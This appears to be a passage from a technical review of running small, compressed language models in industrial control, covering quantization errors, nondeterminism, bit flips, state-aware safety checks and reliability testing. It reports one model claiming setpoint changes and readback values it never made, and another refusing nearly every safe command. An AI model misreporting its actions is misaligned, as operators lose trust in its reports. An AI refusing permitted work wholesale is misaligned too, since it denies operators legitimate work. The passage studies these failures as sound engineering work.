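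The collapsed models failed in different ways. At 2 bits, the largest model usually made up a final answer at the first step, while the 7-billion-parameter model rambled for a median of 9,100 tokens. A time limit would stop the rambling, but a made-up answer can pass for a real one, so plant staff would take much longer to notice it.

Compressing a model to 4 bits can cause damage that its final score doesn't show. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran models as customer-service agents for a simulated telecoms company. Gemma 4 31B completed 66.7% of the tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The 16-bit version had also used nearly all of the false names. The score barely fell because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation and the model usually recovered.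 With only two failed calls allowed, the gap between the two versions' scores grew from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points.

Gemma 4 31B is well above the size range of small models, and the one small model in the study, Qwen 3.5 9B, showed no such damage. Compression had mostly amplified an existing weakness. But a factory can miss the same problem if its command gate refuses invalid calls and lets the model try again, because this works like the allowance of ten. Engineers should therefore count refused calls as well as completed commands.

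Published comparisons give little help in choosing between 8 and 4 bits for a particular job. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) tested how well two models recovered from temporary tool failures. Depending on the prompt, 8-bit Qwen2.5 7B scored anywhere from 50 points lower to 35 points higher than the 4-bit version. With one prompt, 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.3 points higher than its 4-bit version, but it also broke the required output format far more often. When Hu rescored the same logs with a strict parser, the 8-bit version scored 15 points lower. A plant therefore has to run the comparison with its own prompt and parser.

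### Shifted confidence, favourite letters and long manuals

Some designs let a model act only when its probabilities pass a threshold, and compression changes those probabilities. According to *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), 4-bit models tend to be slightly less confident than the originals. For example, if the software discards every action with a probability below 0.20, it will discard a correct action whose probability falls from 0.22 in the original model to 0.18 in the compressed copy.

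The remedy is to calculate the threshold on the device's own build. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and the error rate stayed below the 10% limit every time. Compression had more effect on the share of questions the models answered. A plant that recalculates its threshold may therefore keep its error rate under the limit but send more requests to a person.

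In the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested, compression mostly caused small changes in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), some for the better and some for the worse. The largest apparent loss occurred because compression to 4 bits switched a 135-million-parameter model's more common answer from "yes" to "no" on a set of questions. Its share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, when the correct share was 62%. Even before compression, the model could hardly distinguish questions whose correct answer was "yes" from those whose correct answer was "no".

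Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit compression significantly changed how often each of the eight models chose whichever option came first. In the worst case, a 360-million-parameter model chose the first option 59.5 percentage points more often on one set of questions. A paint-shop model that picks an action by outputting a letter might likewise choose action A more often after compression. Engineers can check for this by assigning the letters to the actions in a different order and running the same requests again.

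Quantization seems to harm performance more on long prompts than on short ones. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that the performance of 4-bit models fell by up to 23% on average when they had to find information in inputs of 128,000 tokens, and that losses grew with input length. In languages other than English, the loss could be up to five times as large. An assistant that passed its tests with two pages of an English manual needs new tests before it is used to search a whole German manual.

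### What a larger model buys

Choosing a smaller model also saves memory, but Siraj and Barbati (2026) show in *When Is Smaller Greener?* that it can have drawbacks. They gave 15 models two long tasks on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. In the first, the model kept a running total of an order. In the second, it changed a customer's five orders one request at a time. The tools replied only "ok", so the model had to keep track of the orders itself.

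| Model | Correct steps, running total | Correct steps, tool calls | Ten correct tool calls in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 91.8% | 83.5% | 17% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98.0% | 91.5% | 41% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 98.8% | 95.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.8% | 94.8% | 58% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7% | 97.0% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.95% | 98.8% | 88% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes every step is equally reliable, which is only roughly true. Each model had 15 conversations per task, too few to separate models with similar results. Still, results clearly improve from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and again from 8 to 27 billion. The typical mistakes in the second task were refunds of the wrong quantity and changes the model had lost track of. In a factory, the equivalent would be a valid command with a wrong number.

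A model's size only roughly predicts how well it calls tools, though. Qwen3 8B did no better than a 3-billion-parameter model from another company. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) found that, on tasks that used live tools, a 4-billion-parameter model beat every model with 7 or 8 billion.

Very small models used to fail mostly in ways that software can detect. Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, tested five older models with fewer than two billion parameters. Each prompt named the tool and every value, so the model only had to copy them into the right format. The best result was 79%, which depended on a program that stripped away surrounding text. Of 1,000 raw replies, five were valid without editing. Among the 658 failures, 588 contained no usable call and three had a wrong value.

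Newer small models rarely make formatting errors. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 2B formatted every answer correctly, but only 65% of its answers were right. Its error rate may look lower to an operator than the older models' because none of its errors triggers an error message.

Training a model for one narrow job can improve its accuracy more than adding parameters. *SimpleTool* (2026) tested models on seven smartphone actions. A model with half a billion parameters got 69.3% right at first and 86.2% after further training on examples of the task. Google's FunctionGemma, with 270 million parameters, reached 85.0%, and Qwen3 4B, eight times the size of the trained model, reached 83.7%. These are good results for models that fit on a phone, but about one action in seven was still wrong. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) adds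 that a specialised 350-million-parameter model may struggle with ambiguous requests and may need frequent retraining as its tools change. A plant that adds an oven might therefore have to retrain its model.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero, the setting at which software always picks the highest-scoring token, because the arithmetic also introduces rounding errors.

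Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor divides long sums among its cores, and the way it divides them determines the order.

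*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order of additions varies on a server. The server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the processor divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The company sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company used arithmetic that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds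 instead of 26.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a model's most likely next word changing between set-ups. On one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of graphics cards and batch sizes. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for a model that reasons at length, compared with 1.7 for a model of similar size that answers directly. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

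A device with one user avoids the main problem because its batch size is always one. A short command also has fewer points than pages of reasoning where a rounding difference could change the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 are the least affected. If the device gives "lower oven 2" a probability of 0.97, a rounding difference will hardly ever change the command.

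Three sources of variation remain, however. First, if two operator panels share one industrial PC, the runtime may batch their requests, which can change the results. Second, runtimes keep a key-value cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed. Thinking Machines Lab points out that some software adds numbers in a different order depending on how much of the prompt is cached, so the first request after a restart could get a different answer from the same request an hour later. Third, the device and the server usually have different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that even arithmetic unaffected by batch size gives different results on different types of graphics processor, and offers a method for making them match exactly.

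In Prejzner's experiment with local models, the task list happened to include pairs with identical prompts, and at temperature zero the outputs differed in 80 of 180 pairs. Yet when Prejzner repeated one set of 80 runs with a different driver version, every output matched the original. The differences may therefore depend on a prompt's position in the series of requests rather than on chance. If so, an engineer would have to replay the earlier requests to reproduce a fault.

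Some compression methods make this worse. Abbas and colleagues tested a common 8-bit method that rounds the weights and, during the calculation, the internal values. Rearranging the batch changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers. Even with one question at a time, adding blank padding to the prompt changed 2.2% to 5.6%. A 4-bit method that rounds only the weights was more repeatable, with at most 0.4% of answers changing in either test. A small classifier in a PLC avoids these problems if its program performs the same additions in the same order on every scan.

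### When the hardware flips a bit

Radiation or ageing can turn a stored 0 into a 1. A second computer running the same model is a good check for random hardware failures like this, but not for the model's learned mistakes. How long the damage lasts depends on where it happens. A flipped bit in the weights stays until the computer reloads them, while one in the key-value cache affects the rest of the conversation. An error in the arithmetic affects a single calculation, but if it changes a token, the model generates the rest of its answer from the wrong token.

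How much a flipped bit changes a weight depends heavily on the bit's position. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest digit bit changes it to about 0.5005. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 65,536, giving 32,768, which can outweigh every other number in the sum.

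A flipped bit does less damage to a 4-bit weight. In the example with the minus sign, it could change a weight by at most 0.8. But each group of weights, often 32 or 128 of them, shares a scale factor that software commonly stores as a 16-bit number. If the highest exponent bit of that factor flips from 0 to 1, every weight in the group becomes 65,536 times too large.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three models with 4 to 8.5 billion parameters. Most flips had no visible effect. The worst average loss was about 4 points on multiple-choice questions and 5 points on tasks that required longer answers. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5% when the flip hit the arithmetic for the first token of the answer, and to 83.1% when it hit a weight at that stage. Flips in the last three or four layers did the most damage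 because few calculations remained to dilute the error.

When a model answers with one letter, the first token is the whole answer. Huang and colleagues suggest generating that token twice and comparing the results before continuing. This takes little compute for a narrow model and detects a temporary fault in the arithmetic, but it misses a damaged weight, which produces the same wrong letter both times.

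Their figures assume that a fault has occurred, so they don't measure how often one would occur in a factory cabinet. Rare cases can also be much worse than the averages. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in a 125-million-parameter model at a rate of three in 10,000, far higher than would occur in working memory. Some of the damaged copies collapsed, and in several of them the researchers traced the collapse to a single bit that was enough to cause it.

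Error-correcting memory stores extra bits from which it can repair a single flipped bit. *ReaLM* (2025) treats it as an effective answer to faults in stored data. But many cheap computers lack it, and Huang and colleagues note that not every graphics processor protects all its memory. A plant whose computers lack it can recalculate the checksum of the loaded weights every night and reload the weights if the checksum has changed.

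Faults in the arithmetic need a different check. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by two rows of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 4). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The computer can also add the rows first, giving (4, 6), and multiply that by the inputs, which gives 56 again. If a flipped bit turns 39 into 47, the outputs add up to 64 instead of 56, which reveals the fault. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly, so the check needs a tolerance and misses small errors.

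A range clamp is simpler still. Engineers record the largest value each layer produces during testing, and the software reduces anything larger to that limit. If the limit is 50, a faulty 32,768 becomes 50. The result may still be wrong, but the faulty value no longer dominates the others. A clamp doesn't correct errors within the normal range.

### Heat, full memory and updates

Throttling, the slowing of a processor when it gets hot, delays the model's answer but doesn't change it. At half speed, a 30-token command that normally takes 1.2 seconds takes 2.4. If the command gate discards anything older than two seconds, it will discard every such command while the processor runs at that speed, and operators will complain. Without that limit, the command still goes through, but it is based on machine data twice as old as usual.

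Memory use grows with the length of a conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the key-value cache takes about 131 KB per token at 16 bits, so a prompt of 32,000 tokens needs 4.2 GB, slightly more than the model's weights at 4 bits. On a device with 8 GB of memory, the operating system may then shut the runtime down, a failure that tests with short prompts would not reveal.

To prevent such crashes, installers often limit the length of the prompt, which can cause a different failure. Tasks in *DynamicMCPBench* used between 3,400 and 25,700 prompt tokens. When a prompt exceeds a limit of 8,000, some runtimes drop its oldest text without reporting an error. That text may be the list of variables or the instruction not to change an oven's settings mid-batch. The failure is harder to notice than a crash because the model's answer is as fluent as before. An ordinary program should count the tokens before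 each request and return an error if the prompt doesn't fit.

Limits on answer length also cause errors. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes putting small models into a phone game, lists replies cut off mid-token among the usual failures. If a command to set an oven to 180 is cut off after "18", the closing bracket is missing and a strict parser rejects it. A lenient parser that adds missing brackets would send 18 to the oven. Repairing a model's output raises its apparent success rate, but rejecting malformed commands to a machine is safer.

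Software updates can change a model's output even if the weights stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab mentions that the same calculation can give a different result with another version of the software library. A new runtime may also format the prompt differently or use a different default limit. Prejzner found matching outputs after a driver change, so an update can be harmless, but only a test could have shown that.

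### Comparing the deployed build with the tested one

If the test evidence comes from a server instead of the device, engineers have to show that the results also hold on the device. They can run the same requests on the server build and the device build and compare the answers one by one. They should first repeat the requests on the server build, in a different order and after a restart, to see how much its answers vary when the build stays the same.

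The result for 1,000 requests might look like this:

| | Device right | Device wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Server right** | 912 | 31 |
| **Server wrong** | 29 | 28 |

The device scores 94.1%, close to the server's 94.3%, but it fails on 31 requests that the server handled correctly. An engineer can read all 31 in an hour. The plant may accept these failures if they are all maintenance requests sent to the wrong team, but it should not if three of them restart the conveyor, whatever the average score. The engineer should also read the 28 requests that both builds got wrong, because the device may have replaced a harmless wrong action with a dangerous one.

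Dutta and colleagues recommend also comparing probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each request, this is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all the options, where *p* is the reference build's probability and *q* is the device's. It is zero if the two agree exactly. If the reference build gives two actions probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 and the device gives them 0.80 and 0.20, both choose the same action, but the divergence is 0.13. A high value suggests that a request has come closer to flipping, and engineers can add more variants of it to the test.

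After a full day of use, the device should run the test in its closed cabinet at the highest permitted temperature, with prompts as long as the real ones. At 1.2 seconds per command, 1,000 requests take 20 minutes, so a plant can repeat the test after every update and compare the results with those of the last approved build.

The same comparison helps diagnose a device that passed but later gives different answers. If its files still match their checksums, a technician can reload the weights and run the test again. If the differences disappear, the likely cause is a flipped bit in memory. If they remain, and an identical device with the same files and settings doesn't show them, the hardware is probably at fault. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) describes a tool that looks for where the damage begins by comparing the model's internal values, layer by layer, with those of a clean copy.

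## Whether a safety check has the information it needs

Even an uncompressed model on faultless hardware can't judge a command correctly if its input lacks the fact that determines whether the command is safe. For example, an operator might type "set machine speed to 100 RPM" at a machine with a light curtain. The machine may run at that speed while the curtain is clear, but must stop while someone is reaching through the beam. The command is worded the same either way, so a check that reads only the text can't tell whether it is safe.

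*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) presents a test built around such commands. Its method, an answerability audit, first records which facts determine the right answer and which of those facts the model receives. If a model never received the state of the light curtain, its wrong answer is not evidence of poor reasoning.

### Why one of the two answers must be wrong

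Suppose a check *f* reads only the text of a command *c*. It returns the same result, *f*(*c*), whether the curtain is clear or interrupted. The right answer is "allow" when the curtain is clear and "deny" when it is interrupted, so the check is wrong in one of the two cases.

Choosing answers at random doesn't help the check. If it allows the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the first case and 1 − *q* in the second, so on average it gets *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 of the two answers right. It gets both right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

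The proof covers every text-only check, whatever its size or training. Adding the machine's rules to the prompt makes no difference, because a rule such as "an interrupted curtain requires zero speed" is the same text in both cases. The operator could add "the curtain is clear", but the operator may be mistaken.

### Fifteen commands in two states

Taukoor and colleagues used a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. The filling station's rules come from a real PLC program, and the researchers wrote the rules for the other two. They combined 35 commands with various machine states to make 50 test cases, 33 unsafe and 17 safe.

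Fifteen of the commands appear in two states that require opposite answers. In 12 of these pairs, the states differ in only one value. For example, "switch the heater on" is acceptable at 40 degrees but not at 92, and "open inlet valve for filling" is acceptable when the tank is half full but not when it is 96% full.

Four downloadable models were asked to answer "allow" or "deny". They received each case first as text alone, then with the rules, and finally with the rules and the current machine values. The researchers ran each prompt five times and scored the most frequent answer. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

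Without machine values, no model reliably distinguished the two cases in each pair. The two Mistral models solved no pairs. Llama 3.1 8B solved one from text alone, and Qwen 2.5 14B solved one from text alone and one with the rules. These successes were due to chance, since both prompts in a pair were identical and the models' answers varied between runs.

The table shows the results with rules and machine values supplied.

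| Check | Pairs solved, of 15 | Unsafe cases allowed, of 33 | Safe cases refused, of 17 | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11 | 4 | 3 | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 20 | 2 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 15 | 68% |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 17 | 66% |
| Conventional rule program | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The two models that did well are above the small size range, and the two small models did badly. The researchers also swapped the machine values within each pair, which reverses the right answers. Mistral Small then got both answers right in 14 pairs, Qwen in 11, Mistral 7B in four and Llama in one. The better models were therefore responding to the values, not just to a longer prompt.

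The rule program applied the same rules that defined the right answers, so its perfect score confirms that the input contained enough information but is not evidence that the rules would keep a real machine safe. If an engineer had forgotten the rule that the filling station's drip tray must be out before the nozzle comes down, the answer key would also have lacked that rule, and the program would still have scored 100%.

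### How a useless check can score 66%

Given only the text, Mistral Small refused all 50 cases and scored 66%, because 33 of them are unsafe. Mistral 7B allowed every case and scored 34%. The scores would have been reversed with 17 unsafe cases and 33 safe ones, but a buyer could easily take the 32-point gap as evidence that the larger model is safer.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of unsafe cases refused and the share of safe cases allowed. Both models score 50% on it. The paired score is stricter and gives both models zero.

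But the paired score doesn't show how many errors of each kind a model makes. With machine values, Mistral 7B scored four pairs and Llama scored none, yet Mistral allowed 20 unsafe cases and Llama allowed one. Llama did so by refusing almost everything, which would make operators want to switch the check off. A plant should therefore ask how many unsafe cases a model allowed and how many safe ones it refused, as well as how many pairs it scored.

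A model may not use the deciding fact even when it has it. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of instructions for the same picture of a home, one safe and one unsafe. In one picture, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill next to the curtains is not. The 13 models in the main comparison got both answers right in 24.1% of pairs on average, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. They approved 88% of the safe instructions but recognised only 30% of the unsafe ones.

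### Filters that read only the text

Many chat products use content filters, which are models trained to flag harmful text. Taukoor and colleagues ran two of these filters on 209 commands without giving the filters rules or machine values.

| Type of command | What decides the answer | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to bypass a protection | The wording | 53 of 87 | 85 of 87 |
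| Claims someone has approved it | Evidence of the approval | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Value out of range | The permitted range | 4 of 35 | 27 of 35 |
| Would violate an interlock | The machine's state | 0 of 28 | 12 of 28 |
| Harmless | Assumes guards and interlocks are in order | 2 of 49 | 26 of 49 |

Llama Guard missed every interlock command. Granite Guardian flagged 43% of them, but it also flagged 53% of the harmless commands, so its warnings don't help an operator identify interlock commands. Granite Guardian caught nearly all requests to bypass a protection, which can be recognized from their wording. A filter can therefore screen out such requests early, as long as another check reads the machine's state.

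Rules alone are enough to catch out-of-range values. Mistral 7B refused 8 of the 35 out-of-range commands when given only the command text, and 32 when also given the permitted ranges. An ordinary range check would catch these values without a model.

Always preferring the most cautious action would not make a text-only check safe, because caution is sometimes the mistake. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) includes 24 scenarios of this kind, six of them about physical equipment. In one scenario, a process is writing heavily to a company's file server. Waiting is sensible if this is the nightly archiving job, but not if a monitor shows that the process is encrypting the files.

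Three filters that received only the proposed action caught none of the 24 mistakes. One of them, a large Llama model with a written company policy, also blocked six of the 24 correct responses. When the same model also received the current state, it caught all 24 mistakes and blocked no correct response. The scenarios were designed so that the right answer depends on the state, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are in practice.

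### Values from the controller and a third answer

Decisions that depend on the machine's state therefore belong in a command gate. Hofmann and colleagues' spray-coating system has no such gate between the model and the controller, though they note that one could be added.

A safety check has to get its values from the controller, not from the model's text. In *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), language models could change setpoints on a working air-drying plant run by a PLC. In one run, GLM-5.2, a model with about 750 billion parameters, issued no command for three hours and ten minutes, but its output reported five setpoint changes in that time, four of them with supposed readback values. Its output twice noted that the setpoint hadn't moved and attributed this to the plant. Models reported changes that never happened in at least four of the 14 runs.

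These inventions did no harm because every write went through a separate program. It checked the variable, the range, the size and frequency of changes, and whether a person had recently written to the plant. If a command passed, the program wrote the value, read it back from the controller and logged the result. It refused 25 of the 61 commands it received.

A value from the controller can also be wrong. In the same plant, one dew-point sensor reads too high, so the operators ignore it. The humidity sensors are unreliable below 5%, where the plant mostly runs, and a humidity reading stuck at 0% once set off a series of shutdowns. Engineers have to specify in the checking program which sensors to trust and what to do when two disagree.

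A model also needs an answer it can give when information is missing. Taukoor and colleagues permitted only "allow" and "deny". Given the rules but no machine values, Qwen produced no clear answer in 37 of 50 cases and Llama in 15. Some of these replies sensibly mentioned the missing values, but the scoring counted them as wrong. Others may have been formatting failures. When the researchers allowed longer answers, both models gave a verdict in every case, but without machine values those verdicts could only be guesses.

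A third option, "defer", would pass the decision to a program or person that has the missing value. Misra and colleagues already treat such an answer as valid in ADMITBench. But deferring needs a time limit, because the machine keeps running in the meantime.

### An approval that is 1.25 seconds old

The information a safety check uses can be complete but out of date by the time the command takes effect. For example, if a model beside the PLC approves speed changes and takes 1.2 seconds to generate a 30-token answer, the information behind each approval is at least 1.2 seconds old when the speed changes.

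| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The gateway reads the light curtain as clear |
| 0.70 s | A worker reaches through the curtain |
| 1.20 s | The model finishes its answer: "allow" |
| 1.25 s | The gateway writes 100 RPM to the PLC |

The answer was right for the reading at 0.00 seconds but wrong at 1.25 seconds. In those 1.25 seconds, a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle completes 125 scans, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers two metres.

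To fix this, the PLC program has to check the light curtain in the same scan in which it applies the new speed, using a reading about 10 milliseconds old. It also has to check on every later scan, because the worker might reach in at 1.30 seconds instead. The curtain's own safety circuit still has to stop the machine if the PLC program fails.

Running the model again with a fresh reading is a poor substitute. The experiment in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) isolates the problem well, although the paper is not a source of factory data.

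In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Qwen3.8 27B had to click on a balloon moving across a screen. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels a second, the model's original click hit it in every trial, but running the model again on a newer image added enough delay to make it miss every time. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed put, running the model again worked in 99% of trials. A second run may therefore help after a change that has finished, such as someone leaving a door open, but not during one that is continuing, such as a tank filling.

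Programmers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) used 66 computer tasks to study it in language-model agents. They rewrote prompts, monitored the data for changes, and merged the check and the action into one tool. Together, these measures only reduced the vulnerabilities from 12% to 8%.

How often an approval expires depends on how fast the system changes. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated computer systems, such as a sensor network, and rechecked approvals that were correct when issued eight control steps earlier. Eight steps would take two seconds if each lasted a quarter of a second. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals were no longer valid.

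Their remedy gives each approval an expiry time, calculated by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change. Suppose a rule forbids opening a tank's inlet valve above 95%, the tank is at 93%, and the level has been rising by 0.5 percentage points per second. The approval then lasts 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 seconds. In the simulations, this cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%.

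The calculation fails if the rate suddenly changes. If a second pump starts and the level rises by two points a second, the tank reaches the limit after one second, three seconds before the approval expires. The method is useless for a light curtain, because the signal switches from clear to interrupted without warning.

Shraga and colleagues also want every approval to record the values it was based on, the time of the reading and what happens if the approval expires, because keeping the old setting isn't always safe. *ETA* (2026), a design for robots, adds a rule for a series of commands. The robot must take a fresh reading after each action before carrying out the next. If fresh readings repeatedly fail to arrive, the robot stops safely.

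### Newer small models and imperfect readings

The experiment by Taukoor and colleagues is small, and the researchers built the test themselves. They ran no commands on real or simulated machines. The four models are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones may well use machine values better, but the proof about text-only checks applies to them too.

The values in the test were also current, complete and clearly named. A real controller may hold hundreds of variables, most of them irrelevant to a given command, and some values may be missing or wrong. Taukoor and colleagues didn't test these conditions, which would probably lower the scores.

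The closest evidence on newer small models comes from household robots. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave models a picture of a room and a robot's complete plan, and asked whether the plan was safe. Half the plans were unsafe, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 57.5% before training on such plans and 82% after. A 2-billion-parameter version scored 87% after training. Two newer content filters scored 57% and 59%.

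The trained models did worse on another 100 plans, half of them safe. In the unsafe plans, each step looks safe on its own but the order makes them dangerous, for example turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside it. The larger model judged 67 of the 100 correctly and the smaller one 60. A factory model would need its own training examples, including sequences like these.

Such a model might still be useful for hazards that nobody has written a rule for. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gives the example of a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. No interlock covers that hazard, but a model with a camera image might detect it. The model should only be able to block an action, because at 87% accuracy its approval can't replace the other checks.

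Doubtful readings are another problem for models. Choi and Kwon gave seven models ethical dilemmas in which new facts made the original choice harmful. On average, the models stuck to that choice in 25% of cases, and in 44% when the prompt described the same facts as unverified. A warning that a sensor may be faulty could similarly lead a model to disregard a real alarm. However, these dilemmas were abstract, and models rarely made this mistake in separate scenarios that presented the facts as monitor or sensor readings. A conventional program can follow a fixed rule that treats a missing or doubtful light-curtain signal as an interrupted beam.

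## Whether testing can show the failure rates that standards require

Engineers can't confirm a language model's behaviour by reading the program, as they can for a fixed rule about a light-curtain signal, so they have to estimate its error rate from tests. Safety standards require very low error rates, and a short calculation shows how much testing is needed to demonstrate each one.

### Fifty correct commands

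Suppose a model gets each command wrong with probability *p*, and a mistake on one command makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of *n* correct commands in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers who see *n* correct commands and no errors can rule out any *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

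Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A test of 300 commands with no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

No model in the experiment by Hofmann and colleagues got all 50 commands right, and even a perfect result would only have shown that the error rate was below 5.8%. The two downloadable models each got 45 right, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 3.3% to 21.8% for the error rate. To show a rate below 1%, a plant needs to test about 300 commands if the model makes no errors, 470 if it makes one and 630 if it makes two.

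The calculation assumes that the test commands are a random sample of what operators will type. In an example from *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user with nine-tenths of their questions from the first set would get 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get 59%. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses, for instance from a few long conversations, can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

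### Three million hours without a failure

For safety functions that act often, standards limit the number of dangerous failures per hour. The same rule works for hours. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Ladkin, 2013) confirms that 3 × 10ˣ hours without a failure give 95% confidence that failures average fewer than one in 10ˣ hours. SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so a plant needs about 3 million failure-free hours to show this at that confidence level.

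| Level | Dangerous failures, fewer than | Failure-free hours | On one device | On 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 125 days |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

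Functions that rarely act are easier to test, because the standard counts their failures per demand. Thirty successful demands are enough for SIL 1 and 30,000 for SIL 4, if testers can trigger each demand realistically.

IEC 61508 recommends this kind of testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard says such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls the standard's annex on this testing sparse and sometimes misleading.

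### One thousand copies of one model

The last column of the table holds only if the 1,000 devices provide separate evidence. That is a much safer assumption for relays, which wear out at different times, than for industrial PCs with identical copies of a model, which tend to make the same mistake when they receive the same input. For example, if a supplier renames a paint, operators in every plant might start typing the new name on the same day. If the model confuses it with another paint, all 1,000 devices can fail that day, even after 3 million device-hours without a failure.

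If all the devices always received the same inputs at the same time, 999 of them would add no evidence. The 125 days would then count as 3,000 hours, enough to show a rate below one failure per 1,000 hours. In most fleets, the inputs are neither identical nor fully independent. A test of 125 days also misses whatever happens only in the rest of the year, such as a heatwave or the annual shutdown.

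Updating a language model, even by editing its prompt, restarts the count of operating hours. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, write that a component with a corrected bug usually has to count as a different component. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixed, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards gives confidence that it didn't. With monthly updates, 1,000 devices collect about 730,000 hours on each version, a quarter of what SIL 2 requires.

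### Two papers from 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

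Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft's requirement, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

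The other is to let several separately written programs vote. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, two fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. Testers therefore can't show that the failures are unrelated, which the 10-billion-hour figure assumes.

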